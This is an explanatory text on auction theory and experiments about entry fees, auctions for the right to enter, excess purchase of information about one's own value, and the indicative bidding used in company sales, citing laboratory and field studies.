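Many real bidders have a similar choice between sellers. In *Revenue Equivalence Revisited* (2006), Ivanova-Stenzel and Salmon let bidders choose between a first-price auction and an ascending auction, and found that more of them entered the ascending auction. The extra competition raised its revenue to about the level of the first-price auction. A seller who charges for entry must therefore consider what bidders could gain from other sellers as well as from staying out.

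### Bidding for the right to bid

A seller who does not know what fee to charge could let bidders compete for admission. Kagel, Pevnitskaya and Ye (2008), in *Indicative bidding*, compared auctioning admission with using non-binding first bids to choose who enters. Six bidders each had an initial value between 500 and 1,500, and two could enter the final auction. Each entrant then learned a further amount, either 500 or 1,500 and independent of the other's, which was added to her initial value.

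In the sessions with non-binding bids, the bidders with the two highest first bids entered the final auction, and each paid a fixed cost of 200. In the entry auction, the two highest bidders each paid the third-highest first bid as a fee, and the seller covered the entry cost. The final auction was a first-price auction under both rules, so the experiment provides more evidence about fees than about the VCG rule.

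In theory, the entry auction always admits the two bidders with the highest initial values. A bidder should offer what entry would be worth to her if she only just qualified. Suppose she just qualifies with an initial value of 1,000. Her rival's initial value would average 1,250, and she could win only by drawing 1,500 when her rival draws 500, which happens a quarter of the time. Her average gain when she wins is 1,000 − 250 = 750, so she should bid 187.5. No one should bid more than 250, and the fee should average 196.5.

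The table shows what happened. The gain is an average over all six bidders, including those who did not enter.

| Rule | Auctions | Charge per entrant | Seller's revenue | Gain per bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding bids | 1–12 | 200 | 2,121 | −7.6 |
| Non-binding bids | 13–25 | 200 | 2,094 | −5.8 |
| Entry auction | 1–12 | 528.5 | 2,393 | −77.3 |
| Entry auction | 13–25 | 280.8 | 1,940 | −2.3 |
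| Entry auction, predicted | | 196.5 | 1,992 | 29.8 |

Bidders at first paid more than two and a half times the predicted fee. Under the entry auction, 21 of 46 participants went bankrupt, compared with 10 of 44 under non-binding bids. Fees later fell, partly because the most reckless bidders had left. By then the entry auction also earned less than non-binding bids, because entrants bid less aggressively in the final auction.

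Each extra unit of the fee was associated with a final bid about 0.2 lower. In a first-price auction this need not be a mistake, because bidders can infer something about the other entrant's initial value from the fee. But the bidders were far from equilibrium, and Kagel and colleagues think it more likely that they were trying to avoid a loss after paying a high fee and expected their rivals to do the same. A bidder who did this in a second-price auction would only hurt herself, and the good might go to someone who values it less. The experiment does not test whether bidders would make that mistake.

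The entry auction also did not reliably select the best bidders. The two bidders with the highest initial values both entered in 21.5% of auctions, compared with 30.4% under non-binding bids and 6.7% if selection were random. A common measure of efficiency divides the entrants' combined initial values by the highest possible total. It was about 90% under both rules, but random selection would score about 78%.

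Kagel and colleagues then tried an entry auction in which each entrant paid her own first bid. Fewer participants went bankrupt (six of 32), but the two best bidders both entered only 16% of the time.

These results are stronger evidence against auctioning admission than against a fee set by the seller. Bidders in the entry auction had to guess both what admission was worth and what others would offer, while with a posted fee they would only have to judge whether admission was worth the fee. Bidders found even that hard. When bids were non-binding, entrants knew they would pay exactly 200 and still lost money on average. Most of the losses came from bidders with low initial values, who won only about a third of the time after entering.

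### Buying too much information

Under the VCG rule, a bidder's gain from learning her own value equals society's gain. *Excess information acquisition in auctions* (Gretschko and Rajko, 2015) tested whether people respond to this incentive in second-price and ascending auctions, each with a high and a low cost of information. Participants did not know their own values but could pay to learn them.

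In most cases, participants bought too much information. Rajko (2012), in *Topics in Behavioural Economics*, reports that a majority bought it even when it cost well above its value to them, and that this persisted with practice. In the ascending auction they also bought too early, and so lost the advantage of waiting that Compte and Jehiel identified.

People who remained uninformed bid significantly less than their average value, the best bid for a risk-neutral bidder. Gretschko and Rajko find that a wish to avoid regret can explain the results, while risk aversion and dislike of unknown odds cannot. Someone who bids her average value may win and then discover that she paid more than the good is worth to her. She can avoid this by learning her value first or by bidding low. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

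In a second experiment, Rajko gave participants all the information they needed to bid, then offered to sell them extra information that could not improve their bids. Many bought it anyway and then bid well below their values, which is unusual in second-price auctions.

Low bids by uninformed bidders also weaken their rivals' incentive to learn. Suppose again that A and B each value a good at 0 or 2 with equal probability, and that B stays uninformed but bids 0.6 instead of 1. If A also stays uninformed and bids 1, she wins and gains 0.4 on average. If she learns her value, she gains 1.4 half the time, or 0.7 on average. Learning is worth 0.3 to her but adds 0.5 to the surplus. If it costs 0.4, she will not learn her value, even though the added surplus would exceed the cost. The VCG rule treats B's bid as B's value, so it gives A the right incentive only if B bids the expected value of 1.

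A modest information fee will deter few people if most buy information at prices well above its value, though in theory a fee could reduce excessive learning. The seller would then collect more than the theory predicts, at the expense of bidders who were already overpaying. Gretschko and Rajko found lower revenue and a less efficient allocation when information cost more, as the theory predicts.

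### Why company sales use non-binding first bids

Sellers of companies and other expensive assets commonly use indicative bidding. An investment bank invites many potential buyers to state roughly what they might pay. It shortlists the most promising, and only they get full access to the asset's data and managers before making binding offers. Kagel and colleagues report that between late 1997 and April 2000, 51 US electric utilities sold or began selling about 22% of the country's utility generating capacity. They found detailed information on dozens of these sales, and the sellers used indicative bidding in every one.

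Sellers shortlist bidders mainly because investigating an asset is expensive. In the sale of a billion-dollar asset, each finalist may spend millions of dollars. Quint and Hendricks (2018), in *A Theory of Indicative Bidding*, point out that sellers bear some of these costs indirectly, as they do in McAfee and McMillan's model. Sellers also limit the number of finalists because they can run only so many data rooms and every additional visitor may leak secrets.

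A shortlist also reassures buyers that they will not face too many rivals. Ke and colleagues report that the 2020 sale of the airline Virgin Australia drew about 20 potential buyers and at least eight indicative bids, followed by a shortlist of four. Another potential buyer, Brookfield, reportedly withdrew because it did not want to compete in a group of more than two at such short notice.

The reason the first bids are non-binding is less obvious. If bids cost nothing, a buyer who expects to gain from entering should exaggerate to make sure of a place, and a buyer who does not should stay out. No equilibrium can then exist in which slightly stronger buyers always bid slightly more. Quint and Hendricks show that bids can still sort buyers into a few broad groups. A high bid improves a buyer's chance of admission mostly when she will face strong rivals, so weaker buyers prefer to bid low and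 enter only if competition is limited.

Binding fees should sort buyers better. Ke and colleagues report that, in Lu, Ye and Feng (2021), the seller maximizes expected revenue by approaching the most optimistic buyers in turn and charging them non-refundable fees. But buyers would have to pay before examining the asset, which Ke and colleagues consider unattractive when the examination is itself expensive. Kagel and colleagues add that such fees are difficult to calculate, and that in their experiment the simpler rule selected entrants at least as well and caused fewer bankruptcies.

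Kagel and colleagues caution against applying results from undergraduates directly to companies with expert advisers. A bank that regularly sells companies could probably set a sensible fee, and bidders could probably work out whether to pay it. Sellers use indicative bidding widely, which shows that they find it workable, but without comparable sales that charged a fee, we can't tell how much a fee would have earned them.

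### Participation outside the laboratory

Carpenter and co-authors ran 20 charity auctions at each of four preschools. Sealed first-price auctions attracted more bidders and raised more money than second-price or all-pay auctions. Participation was especially low in the all-pay auctions. Losers pay in these auctions, as they do when there is an entry fee, so charging a fee may also keep bidders away. However, an all-pay bidder at least knows her value and chooses how much to risk.

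Each additional bidder was associated with a 4.4% increase in the fraction of an item's retail value that the auction raised. Popular items may both attract more bidders and sell for more, so attracting one more bidder would not necessarily raise revenue by that amount.

Selection also makes it harder for a seller to calculate a fee from field data. Quint and Hendricks observe that when entry is costly, researchers estimating the distribution of values must allow for how the bidders were selected. Past bids come only from people who chose to enter, who tend to be those with the most promising initial estimates. If the seller treats these entrants as typical, it will overestimate what potential bidders expect to gain and set a fee that too many of them refuse.
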